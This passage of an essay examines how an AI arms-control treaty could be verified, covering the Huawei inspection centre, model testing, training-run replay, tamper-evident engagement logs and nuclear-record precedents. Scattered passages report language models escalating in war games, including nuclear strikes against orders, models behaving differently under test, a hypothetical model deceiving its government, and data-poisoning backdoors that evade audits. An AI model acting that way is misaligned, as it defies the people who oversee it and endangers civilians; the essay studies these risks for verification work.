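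The NCSC attributed the defects to poor engineering and did not believe that they came from interference by the Chinese state. That judgement covers only the defects that the centre found, and doesn't rule out that someone had hidden anything else. A deliberate back door may look just like an ordinary mistake.

### What the access did for trust

An April 2026 article in the German political magazine IPG-Journal argues that a lack of trust and political will is a greater obstacle to AI arms control than technology, and uses Huawei as an example. The company accepted British technical reviews and offered its source code for inspection at a centre in Brussels, yet many European countries rejected its 5G equipment for political reasons. The British record only partly supports this argument.

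Years of inspection did not persuade the British government to trust Huawei. The NCSC wrote in 2020 that the government had always considered the company a higher risk. If anything, inspection lowered confidence, because inspectors kept finding defects.

But inspection helped Britain use equipment from a company it didn't trust. In January 2020, when the board could still offer only "limited" assurance, the government decided to keep high-risk suppliers out of the sensitive core of the 5G network but let them supply up to 35 percent of the access network, which connects devices to phone masts. The board had explained the year before that it could offer even limited assurance only because the centre's work had given a fairly good understanding of the defects.

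The government reversed its decision six months later. According to the UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027*, operators could not buy new Huawei 5G equipment after December 2020 and had to remove their existing equipment by the end of 2027. The announcement followed new American sanctions, which cut Huawei off from chips that depended on American technology. The sanctions also disrupted the inspections, because the centre belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, which was on the American sanctions list. Huawei could no longer send the centre the affected designs and binaries. The NCSC concluded that Britain's strategy for managing the risk was not viable while these restrictions lasted, and that it might never gain confidence in equipment that Huawei redesigned without American technology.

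How far politics drove the ban is open to argument. RUSI's *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, says the advice to ministers reflected Huawei's ability to supply equipment rather than a new view of China's intentions, though it describes a sharp decline in China's standing in Britain that year. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations places the ban amid American pressure, the pandemic and China's crackdown in Hong Kong. The inspectors could have done their job well under either account. A third country's sanctions could still stop them, a weakness that any inspection scheme with foreign equipment or foreign staff might share.

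The centre moved to a new company outside the sanctions in November 2020. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) records good progress on specific faults but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board also complained that a contractual matter had, in practice, limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and it insisted on that freedom. Arms inspectors would need it even more, since a state that chooses what they see can steer them away from a violation.

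Britain had advantages that arms inspectors would lack. Huawei wanted to sell to British operators and stood to lose customers if it refused inspection, while a state gains nothing comparable by showing a rival its drone software. British companies also had the equipment in their own networks, whereas a rival would keep its drones in its own hangars.

### Reading a model

Huawei's inspectors were examining conventional software, which engineers can read line by line. Inspectors can largely check the use rule in the same way, without the weights. But governments may want to promise more, such as that a model advising commanders won't make them more likely to escalate in a crisis. To check that, inspectors would have to know how the model behaves.

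Giving an inspector a copy of the weights creates an obvious risk of theft, but the inspector could then count them, run the model and calculate a hash. Inspectors could later use the hash to check whether the state had installed the model they had tested. They could read a conventional program's source code and find the line that checks for the officer's approval, but they couldn't find such a rule by reading the weights, because no single number among billions means "attack only if ordered".

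Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what a model's weights do. They look for parts of a network that correspond to ideas people recognise, and trace how those parts combine to produce an answer. Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods aren't yet mature enough to provide conclusive evidence that AI experts everywhere would accept.

In a treaty, it matters a great deal whether both sides accept a finding. An interpretability researcher might report that part of a model becomes active when the model evaluates a first strike, and the owner's researchers might answer that the same part responds to any mention of missiles. The two sides would have no agreed benchmark for settling the dispute, whereas the inspectors who took neutron readings at Soviet missile bases had one. Interpretability could still help inspectors decide what to test next, which requires much less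 certainty than an accusation does.

### Testing a model

Inspectors can also present the model with many situations and record what it does. The IPG-Journal article favours this approach and argues that states need to open only the models most likely to pose a security risk, along with the related data. That would make inspection more manageable, but if the owner decides which models those are, inspectors face the problem that the HCSEC board complained about.

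Tests are good at showing that a bad behaviour exists, since one recorded case is enough. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of rival nations while another model worked out the consequences of their actions. All five showed a statistically significant tendency to escalate at the start, sometimes suddenly. Most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 2025 in twelve newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the results are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. They still show that a simulation can bring out dangerous behaviour that nobody asked for.

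It is much harder to show that a behaviour is absent. Suppose a model wrongly escalates in a fraction *p* of all situations of a certain kind. The chance that inspectors see no escalation in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If they want that chance to be at most 5 percent, they can rule out only values of *p* above roughly

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a model completes 3,000 tests without wrongly escalating, inspectors can be 95 percent confident that its rate of wrongful escalation is below one in 1,000. If it handles 1,000 such situations a day in wartime, it could still wrongly escalate about once a day. The calculation assumes that real crises resemble the tests, but the crises that matter most are likely to be unusual. Models may also behave differently when someone is testing them.

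Fujimoto and Benz go further and argue that no existing method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. In their example, two nations sign an agreement and each lets an AI model guide its decisions. If one model deceived its own government and attacked against orders, nobody could detect this. They conclude that no arms control agreement could realistically be enforced if militaries deployed models like those in the experiments.

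This conclusion seems right for promises about how a model will behave, but too strong for promises about what it can control. Inspectors who put a model in a quarantine zone already assume the worst about it, and they don't need to predict its decisions if it has no way to fire a weapon. Fujimoto and Benz themselves suggest that nations might do best to insist that their adversaries keep humans in control, because fully autonomous systems could be more dangerous than an adversary's officers, even if nobody trusts those officers.

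Even a model that cannot launch an attack can influence the people who can. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles to Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was supposed to pass the warning on. Petrov judged it a false alarm, and the satellites had in fact mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether military AI would leave room for this kind of disobedience. Inspectors can check in the source code whether an officer's refusal would stop an attack. But they cannot learn from the code whether an officer with a few minutes to decide would dare to refuse, because that depends on training, orders and the machine's past record.

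## What would training data show, and can a training history be checked?

Inspectors who can't read a model's weights may still be able to read its training examples. Suppose an air force trains a model on drone photographs in which people have boxed objects and labelled them "tank", "radar" or "command post". An inspector can see from the labels what the air force wants the model to find. A language model's purpose would be almost as plain if its training data included thousands of reports on missile design. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) argues that useful and harmful models need the same chips and differ at most in their code and data.

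Training data can also help inspectors decide what to test. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that an auditor who finds texts on hacking in the data knows which dangerous skills to look for.

But inspectors can't tell from the data how a state will use the model. Labelled photographs of tanks could train a model that guides missiles, or one that monitors a ceasefire. A state may not even need military data, since a chatbot trained on public text can help plan an attack. The photographs also don't show whether an officer has to approve a strike, so training data are of little use for checking the use rule.

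They matter more for the development rule, because a state that hides half of its data can declare a training run at half its true size.

Inspectors who receive a data set have to check whether it contains anything forbidden and whether the model was trained on it. A state could hand over harmless data largely unrelated to the model's training, or the real data with the forbidden part removed.

### Searching the declared data

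The ten trillion word fragments in the earlier example are about 7.5 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute during working hours would need about 250,000 years to finish them, so software has to do most of the searching.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests several ways to check training data. A program can test whether word frequencies are roughly what one would expect for the declared type of text. The developer can show where a random sample of the data came from, for instance by giving its position in a public data set. Another AI model can read all the data and flag suspicious material, though a developer might disguise that material to avoid detection.

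*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the example of a rule limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data, and a program could measure that share. A ban on "military" data would be much harder to apply, because a satellite picture of a harbour may or may not be military. A state also can't trace its own drone photographs to a public source, and showing them to inspectors would reveal how good its cameras are.

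### Replaying the training

To find out whether the model learned from the declared data, inspectors could repeat the whole training run and compare the results. Choi and colleagues reject this as far too expensive, because a government that did it routinely would spend as much on computing as all the developers it audits. Shavit proposed repeating only small parts of the run, building on earlier work about how developers could prove that they had trained a model themselves. With the additions of Choi and colleagues, the check works roughly like this:

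1. Before training starts, the developer gives the inspectors hashes of the code and the data, which would expose any later change.
2. The developer uses the hash of the data to generate random numbers, which set the model's starting weights and the order of the examples.
3. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment, and records its hash. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment.
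4. Once the inspectors have all the hashes, they pick some segments at random.
5. The developer loads the code, data and checkpoints for those segments onto a computer that both sides trust, which confirms that the files match the hashes.
6. This computer starts from the first checkpoint of each segment, trains on the declared examples, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The second step makes it hard to invent a suitable data set afterwards, because changing a single bit would change the order of all the examples and the checkpoints would no longer match. The fourth step has to come after the developer hands over the hashes, because a developer who knew the selection in advance could prepare those segments honestly and falsify the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a more recent scheme, has the same safeguard. The fifth step may be the hardest to arrange, since rival states would have to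 agree on a computer, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

Inspectors can confirm a training run that a state has declared by replaying it, but this won't reveal undeclared runs. To detect those, Shavit proposes that AI chips record, at random moments, a hash of the weights in their memory. Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, and the owner would have to produce a training history that explains each hash.

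Shavit estimated that in a world with 10 million AI chips, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any training run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. By Epoch AI's count, the world now has about twice as many frontier chips as Shavit assumed, and the number of inspections needed rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips. The number of inspectors would still be manageable, but many existing chips lack the security features that such records require.

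*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes another method, which does not rely on the chips. Inspectors' equipment would hash all traffic entering or leaving a data centre, and the owner would later have to show that the declared work accounts for it.

### The first experiments

Choi and colleagues tested their methods mainly on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights. They trained it on 8.8 billion word fragments and saved a checkpoint after every 1,000 of its 18,000 training steps. (In each step, the computer processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights.)

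In one experiment, a model did unusually well on the examples it had just seen, and this advantage faded as training went on. The same pattern appeared in other models with up to a billion weights, and more clearly in the larger ones. Inspectors can use this as a quick test: if a checkpoint does no better than usual on the data that the developer says came just before it, something is wrong. By testing 1 percent of the examples in every segment, inspectors could check the whole run with about 1.3 percent of the computation used for training.

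The quick test worked well when the developer had left some of the declared data out of training, even if only 5 percent of a segment was missing. But it failed when the developer had secretly added data, because inspectors can't test a model on examples they don't know about. This is a serious weakness for arms control, because inspectors most want to find the secret data.

Replay did detect the additions. In one test, Choi and colleagues added 5 percent of a different kind of data, computer code, to a single segment. The replayed result clearly differed from the declared checkpoint. The weights had also changed unusually far during that segment, so inspectors would have known where to look. However, Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

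The check is also poorly suited to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. A drone that learns to manoeuvre in a simulator produces its training data during training, so the developer can't commit to the data in advance. This is a large gap for military AI and for the leading language models, whose developers also use reinforcement learning.

A state may try to forge its training evidence. Researchers have published several ways to fool earlier versions of the check, and Choi and colleagues' defences address all the practical ones known at the time. Nobody has proved that new forgeries are impossible. Shavit points out that inspectors have an advantage because a cheat has to commit to a false history without knowing which tests it will face. Inspectors could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does.

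### How many segments are enough?

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and inspectors replay *n* segments, which they pick at random. The chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the segments are false and inspectors replay 300 chosen at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one false segment is about 95 percent. If only 0.1 percent are false, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and inspectors would need to replay about 3,000 segments to bring it back to 95 percent.

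The formula assumes that the developer can't predict or influence the selection and that replay always exposes a false segment. If replay exposed only half of them, the chance in the first example would fall from 95 to 78 percent. If the false segments differed too little from honest ones for replay to expose them, the chance would be zero however many segments were replayed.

The formula doesn't include the length of the run, so checking a very large run can take relatively little computation. The training run in the earlier example took 10,000 chips about 17 days. If the developer divided it into 100,000 segments, each would take the whole cluster about 15 seconds. A trusted computer with 100 chips could then replay 300 segments in a little over five days.

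However, the developer would have to save 100,000 checkpoints. For a model with 100 billion weights, each checkpoint would take up about a terabyte if it included everything needed to resume training. Saving fewer checkpoints would make the segments longer, so each replay would take more computation. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could save few checkpoints at first, then retrain any segment the inspectors select and save more checkpoints along the way. Inspectors would then replay only a piece of that segment, but they might choose a piece without the fault.

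Random sampling is good at catching a state that lies about a substantial part of its training, such as one that hides a tenth of its data throughout the run, but it is very bad at catching a small, concentrated change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few data points are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. If those data points were all in one of the 100,000 segments, replaying 300 segments chosen at random would have a 0.3 percent chance of including that segment.

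Inspectors can improve on these odds by also replaying segments that look suspicious. *ReplayAudit* (2026) ranked training steps by how unusual the developer's reported figures were. The ranking was better at finding steps where the weights had changed by the wrong amount than at finding steps the developer had skipped.

### When honest machines disagree

A replay can produce different weights even if the developer has been honest. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total.

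*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) shows how the order of addition can change the result, using the numbers 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in a common 16-bit format. Adding the first two gives 0, and then adding 1 gives the correct answer, 1. But if the computer first adds −65,504 and 1, it rounds the result back to −65,504 because the format can't hold −65,503. Adding 65,504 then gives 0.

AI chips split long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. Badash and colleagues ran the same short calculation on two Nvidia chips and got 0 on one and 0.0020 on the other. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, and each step starts from the previous step's results, so small differences can grow.

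One solution is to accept small differences. Choi and colleagues did this by measuring how much honest repetitions differed and treating only larger differences as suspicious. But Badash and colleagues warn that a dishonest operator could hide a harmful change within whatever margin the inspectors allow. A treaty would also have to set the margin, and the two sides could disagree about it.

Since 2025, researchers have made progress on removing the differences. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that an auditor can repeat any of its 80,957 training steps and get the same result, down to the last bit. They made every machine add numbers in the same order, an approach that *Verde* (2025) had already described. An ordinary computer can replay a step, though more slowly than the 48 Nvidia chips that trained the model. With exact replay, inspectors no longer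 need to allow a margin, and any mismatch means that something in the declared history is wrong.

However, training took about five times as much computing as with ordinary, optimised software, and few states would accept that for their most important models. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considerably reduced this overhead for training with 4-bit numbers. Its software checks whether a sum is free of rounding error, in which case the order of addition doesn't matter. If it can't confirm this, it calculates the sum exactly. The software produced identical results on AMD and Nvidia chips, and in the main speed tests, on AMD chips, training took 12 to 60 percent longer than with the ordinary 4-bit method.

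Badash and colleagues worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add, and wrote a program that imitates them exactly on an ordinary processor. The developer's training software stays unchanged and loses no speed, but the program covers only the multiplication of tables of numbers, which is the main operation in training.

These results challenge the assumption Choi and colleagues made in 2023 that no two training runs could match exactly, but they don't yet amount to a working inspection system. By the rule of thumb given earlier, Donaghy and colleagues' model took about 1/1,500 of the compute needed for the model with 100 billion weights. Rhyner and colleagues compared the AMD and Nvidia chips over only 200 training steps. Neither team tested Chinese AI chips, which inspectors would probably encounter in China.

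Ansari judged in April 2026 that such systems still need research before they can withstand determined cheating. Two months later, Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) wrote in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that enforcing limits on training compute still depends on developers' own reports.

Even a perfect replay proves only that the declared code and data produced the declared weights. The replay will still match those weights if the data contains forbidden material that nobody has spotted. Inspectors therefore have to search the data as well.

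### After the declared run

A developer can change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data. A state could declare the training of a general model, pass every check, and then fine-tune a copy to select targets. In *ReplayAudit*'s experiment, 100 steps of fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights took about six minutes. Shavit's scheme does not cover training this small, and the development rule would not require a state to declare it.

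Inspectors can replay fine-tuning if the state declares it. The *ReplayAudit* experiment included two false reports and one skipped step, and the check rejected the record after about two and a half minutes of computing. Undeclared fine-tuning would at least change the model's hash, and according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proving which version of a model is running is feasible with current methods. But inspectors would still have to find the copy the military actually uses.

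If inspectors find a changed model, they may be able to learn something about the change from its weights. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Given one model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests and a similar one fine-tuned for a harmless purpose, the test gave the harmful model the higher score about 99 percent of the time. This result may not carry over to military fine-tuning, such as training a model to recognise tanks. Inspectors would need a comparable collection of models with known military fine-tuning, as well as a trusted copy of the original model.

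Researchers have also developed tests of whether a model learned from particular documents. *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) applies such tests to books, scientific papers, computer-generated text and medical questions. An inspector could use them to check a tip about a specific set of files, but they are little help with secret data the inspector has never seen.

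### Research records

Scher's paper deals with the broader problem of verifying a halt to research that could lead to AI far more capable than humans. Several of the 28 measures it lists rely on records that researchers produce before and during training. Organisations doing sensitive work would keep meeting notes, code changes and lists of computing jobs, and give inspectors selected records on request. They could also enter their code in a digitally signed ledger, which would make later alterations easier to detect. Inspectors could compare the records and code with the products the organisations release.

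These records could show what a model is for, which training data leave unclear. A memo asking for a model that picks targets faster than an officer can would be much better evidence of the model's purpose than a folder of tank photographs. Scher thinks organisations would accept record-keeping more readily than permanent inspectors in their offices, but that records give weaker evidence than inspectors do.

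Scher also suggests that researchers register their plans in advance. If inspectors later found a forbidden project, either the authorities would have misjudged a registered plan or the researchers would have evaded registration, so it would be harder to claim an innocent mistake. AI systems could screen code and experiment logs for forbidden work and report only what matters for compliance, so human inspectors would see less. Both sides would have to trust the screening system and be sure that it receives all the code.

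A state could still keep its forbidden research out of the records. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the new methods behind two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half of these methods, far too few for outsiders to detect reliably. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, and expects it to get worse as AI systems do more of the work, because a secret project will then need fewer people who might talk to inspectors.

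## Can operational logs prove that a human made the decision?

Software and training data may reveal what a weapon could do, but not who ordered a particular attack. Inspectors need a record of the attack to determine that.

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) concluded that a ban on autonomous weapons would need operational logs. They considered a drone that finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself but waits for a person to authorize the attack. Removing the person could be as simple as changing a software setting. To show that no such setting exists, inspectors would have to search every program on board, which they thought virtually impossible and far too intrusive for states to accept. They proposed keeping the software closed to inspectors and checking each use of force afterwards.

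Mittelsteadt's later idea of opening only the trigger to inspection partly answers this objection, because inspectors would have much less to search. But an approved checkpoint shows only what can fire the weapon, so a treaty might well also use logs, which record what actually fired it.

### One engagement in the glass box

In the 2013 scheme, the operator's console and the weapon each carry a small recorder. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", as opposed to a black one, because its hardware and software are open for anyone to study. An attack by one drone might go like this, with invented times:

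| Time | What happens | What the equipment stores |
|---|---|---|
| 21:40:10 | The console shows the drone's camera picture, in which software has labelled a vehicle "rocket launcher" | The picture and the label |
| 21:40:31 | The operator selects the vehicle with a cursor | The command, and a video of the operator's hands |
| 21:40:52 | With the commander's authority, the operator presses the fire button | Codes that identify both people, from physical keys that they carry |
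| 21:40:52 | The console's glass box calculates a hash of everything above | The hash and a time stamp |
| 21:40:54 | The missile leaves the drone, whose own glass box senses the launch | The time of launch, and a hash of the drone's data |
| 21:40:55 | The console's hash and time stamp reach the drone by radio | A second copy, in the drone's glass box |

The state keeps the full record. A treaty organisation stores only the hashes and time stamps. Its inspectors copy these during regular visits and check that the boxes work. This database would be useless to a spy. It would also be small, since a million engagements at 40 bytes each take up 40 megabytes.

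Suppose six months later a neighbouring country complains that software chose this target. The treaty organisation asks for the record and finds that its hash matches the stored one, so nobody has altered the record since the night of the attack. The order came two seconds before the launch, and the copy in the drone's box shows the drone was in contact with that console. If software had fired and an officer had approved the shot afterwards, the console's time stamp would be later than the launch.

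Altmann expects states to hand over records after some months, probably not much more than a year, when an enemy can no longer use them in the fighting. The organisation could pick attacks at random as well as respond to complaints. Armed forces already routinely record their remote-controlled attacks, so Altmann considers the extra cost negligible.

The scheme would work less neatly in war than in the table. The order and the launch are two seconds apart, so if two clocks differed by three seconds, the launch could appear to come before the order, and a compliant attack would look like a violation. Jamming could stop the hash from reaching the drone. Gubrud and Altmann would also exempt some defences that have to react to incoming missiles and shells faster than a person can, so inspectors would need to know which launches are exempt.

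### Lies that a hash doesn't catch

A matching hash proves only that the record hasn't changed since the box sealed it. The state could have given the box a false record, for example by playing a stored video of someone's hands while software gave the order. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command came from a particular person, and aim for a trail of evidence that is hard to forge.

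Forgery is hard because the false record has to be ready before the missile launches and has to fit a scene that nobody could predict. A cheat can't write it after a complaint, because the hash already exists by then. But the drone's pictures could be genuine, in which case the cheat would need to fake only the human operator's part. Visits to control stations would help detect this, because a station that reports 200 engagements a day needs a good number of operators, and an inspector can count the seats for them.

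A state might also leave an attack out of the log. To counter this, Gubrud and Altmann propose registering every remotely operated weapon with the treaty organisation and giving the weapon's box its own sensor to detect shots, so that it doesn't depend on the drone's software. The country under attack also has records. If it counts 40 drone strikes in a week and the organisation holds 37 time stamps, three strikes need explaining, though the accused state could say that they were artillery shells or another country's drones.

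Drones that blow themselves up with their target are a harder case. Altmann suggests that these drones send their data to the control station just before attacking, and that the station calculate both hashes. Inspectors would then lose the separate record on the weapon, their best protection against forgery. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need work and that nobody has systematically studied how a state might cheat. In the meantime, states could try the boxes voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

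The use rule requires a human to approve each major operation, so the most important record is the order to begin. A glass box at headquarters could seal that order, and every later record could include the order's hash, so that inspectors could trace each shot back to an officer. A shot without this link would be suspicious. This would partly fill the gap left by inspections of individual drones, but only if the order is sent through a computer rather than by telephone.

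### Approval without judgement

Even a truthful log may record a human approval that meant very little. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Iran war, American cruise missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. They used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images with other intelligence, classifies targets and recommends weapons.

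The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as military. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon inquiry. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that officials told Bloomberg some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data, and no evidence has emerged that its software malfunctioned.

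*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) differs in emphasis, reporting that former officials blame the people who compiled the target lists over many years. Reviewers would normally have rechecked the target in the day or two before the strike, but their information was outdated and gave them little reason to doubt the target.

The two accounts agree that people were involved, and the American commander in the region has said that humans kept final authority over what to attack. If that was true at Minab, a glass box would have sealed a record of a genuine approval, and inspectors would have found that the United States had complied with the use rule.

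A better log would record how long the officer took to approve each target and what the officer looked at first, including the date of the satellite picture on the screen and whether anyone opened a newer one. Inspectors would need to know how many people shared the work. With a thousand targets in 24 hours, one person would have had 86 seconds for each, too little time to study any of them, but fifty officers working twelve hours each would have had 36 minutes per target. Inspectors should also be careful with written reasons, because Maven uses Anthropic's Claude model to draft a legal justification for each strike, according to Military Times. A file may therefore contain a careful argument that no person thought through.

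Gubrud and Altmann complained that a Pentagon directive defined the "selection" of a target so loosely that an operator might only have to say "Go". By their standard, a commander must be able to tell fighters from civilians without relying on a machine's assessment, and must hold fire otherwise. But when the Geneva experts agreed their text in September 2026, the United States and Russia wanted looser rules on how people check the targets that AI proposes, according to the American news site Common Dreams. Without an agreed minimum, inspectors could report that an approval took two seconds but would have no standard for judging whether that was too short.

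### Evidence from wreckage

A state that has signed nothing won't hand over any logs. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, argues that investigators should look for violations on the battlefield instead of in factories. A simple autonomous weapon requires only basic programming, and hobbyists have built paintball guns that find and shoot their own targets. Wars, on the other hand, leave a lot of evidence lying around. Russia and Ukraine have both fielded more than a million drones and lose them in great numbers. (Numbers like these would also make it a huge task to register every drone.)

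A recovered drone may contain flight logs, pictures and software. Kallenborn regards the inability to receive commands as strong evidence that a drone is autonomous, and the lack of a special AI chip as strong evidence that it isn't. The second inference looks weaker, because ordinary processors can also run AI. Finding an AI chip isn't conclusive either, since human-piloted drones use them too. Military drones may encrypt their data or destroy themselves, and investigators often have no reference copy of the software to compare with what they recover.

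Investigators in Ukraine were able to learn more. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian Molniya drone heading for a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, describes what Ukrainian officers, drone experts and a forensic team concluded from the wreckage of this drone and others in the city. They found that people had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it was to choose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks.

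The drones had cameras but no antennas. The one that killed the three civilians flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). Investigators found that the drones carried the Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said its contents were not encrypted, so experts could see the terrain pictures used to keep the drone on course and the code that listed what it had been trained to attack.

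The missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, because pilots in this war also steer drones through fibre-optic cables, and some drones fly to fixed coordinates without choosing anything. The code for recognising propane tanks is better evidence, because a drone that only follows coordinates wouldn't need it.

Outsiders have confirmed only part of this. Ukrainian officials showed New York Times reporters two drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified its computer from the reporters' photographs. Meduza notes that the newspaper's article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The investigators also work for a country at war with Russia, and whoever holds a captured computer can load files onto it. A treaty organisation would want its own copy of the code and a list of everyone who had handled the machine. Still, the Ukrainian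 case is far more detailed than an earlier one from Libya. A 2021 UN report alleged that a Turkish-made drone had hunted down retreating soldiers there, and the head of Turkey's defence industries denied that anyone had used it that way.

If the Ukrainian findings are right, the attack used what the Geneva delegates would call an autonomous weapon. The attack may still have complied with the use rule, since a Russian officer presumably approved the operation. A treaty requiring glass boxes would detect this drone even if its computer were encrypted, because the drone had no antenna and so couldn't receive a hash from a console.

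### Fifteen years of uranium records

Nuclear inspectors have long had to judge records that a state wrote about itself. The operating records of nuclear plants are a closer precedent for military logs than telemetry from missile tests, because inspectors had to reconstruct events years later.

South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and declared its stock of nuclear material to the IAEA. The country didn't disclose in the declaration that it had built and dismantled nuclear weapons, as the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, points out. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check whether the declaration was complete, so it had to work out how much enriched uranium South Africa's plants had ever produced.

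The inspectors did this partly by calculating a balance. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the kind that bombs need. An enrichment plant doesn't make any more of it. The plant only separates the uranium into a small enriched product and a large depleted remainder, so

uranium-235 fed in = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the remainder + losses.

A plant that takes in 1,000 kilograms of natural uranium takes in about 7 kilograms of uranium-235. If the declared product contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235 and the leftover uranium contains 2, the inspectors have to find out whether the missing kilogram stuck to the pipes, is a measurement error, or is in a hidden store.

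IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reports an apparent discrepancy at both of the country's enrichment plants. Managers at the older plant had considered depleted uranium almost worthless and hadn't measured it carefully. But inspectors had the plant's records of electricity consumption, running stages and transfers to other sites, which all agreed with the declared production. They also took many samples of the uranium, and a year later, after going through thousands more records, they had substantially reduced the discrepancy at that plant. IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) concludes that the declared quantity of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

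The inspectors also checked that the records were genuine. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a collection of their recollections from the American national laboratory PNNL, describes how the FBI and agencies from other countries dated samples of the ink and paper, and all got the right dates. One inspector, who had reconstructed fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator, learned to recognise the individual record-keepers' habits and didn't believe that anyone could have faked them. The inspectors were lucky to have so many records, because the rules required South Africa to keep only five years' worth.

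In March 1993, South Africa's president announced that the country had once had nuclear weapons. It had completed six. The inspectors' judgement about the uranium still held, but the production records hadn't shown what the uranium was for. One inspector in the PNNL collection says the quantity was a clue, because the research reactor South Africa made fuel for could never have needed so much. The physical evidence was easy to misread too. In 1992 the team visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and saw a building that its hosts described as a store and workshop. The team found no evidence of nuclear testing, and there had been no test, but South Africa had dug two shafts there in the 1970s to prepare for one.

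North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium slowly turns into americium, which chemists remove when they separate the plutonium from spent fuel, so the americium in a sample shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Samples from North Korea pointed to several separations, contradicting its declaration. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), a report for the US Congress, states that North Korea was hiding the extent of its past production.

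In May 2008, during negotiations over its nuclear programme, North Korea gave an American delegation about 18,000 pages of operating records, according to the State Department's *Update on the Six-Party Talks* (2008). The Arms Control Association describes them as daily logs, production notes and receipts from a reactor and a plutonium separation plant, going back to 1986. The Washington Times (2008) reported that the American envoy thought the set appeared complete.

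A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day, so analysts could use the logs to estimate how much plutonium North Korea had. But they needed samples from the site to test whether the logs were true. The verification arrangement North Korea accepted that October didn't include sampling, and talks in December failed to add it. The Americans therefore couldn't check the 18,000 pages of logs with the kind of test that had exposed the 1992 declaration.

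Military logs will mostly be digital, so inspectors can't date them by analyzing ink, as they can with paper records. A computer can fabricate fifteen years of consistent logs in an afternoon, including the habits of invented record-keepers. A state that wants others to believe its logs in 2036 should probably start depositing hashes of them now.

### Balancing the books of a data centre

Data centres keep logs for their own purposes, because the operator needs to know who used which chips and for how long. For the development rule, under which states must declare large training runs, inspectors could check these logs with a balance much like the one for uranium:

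chip-hours available = chip-hours in logged jobs + idle time + repairs.

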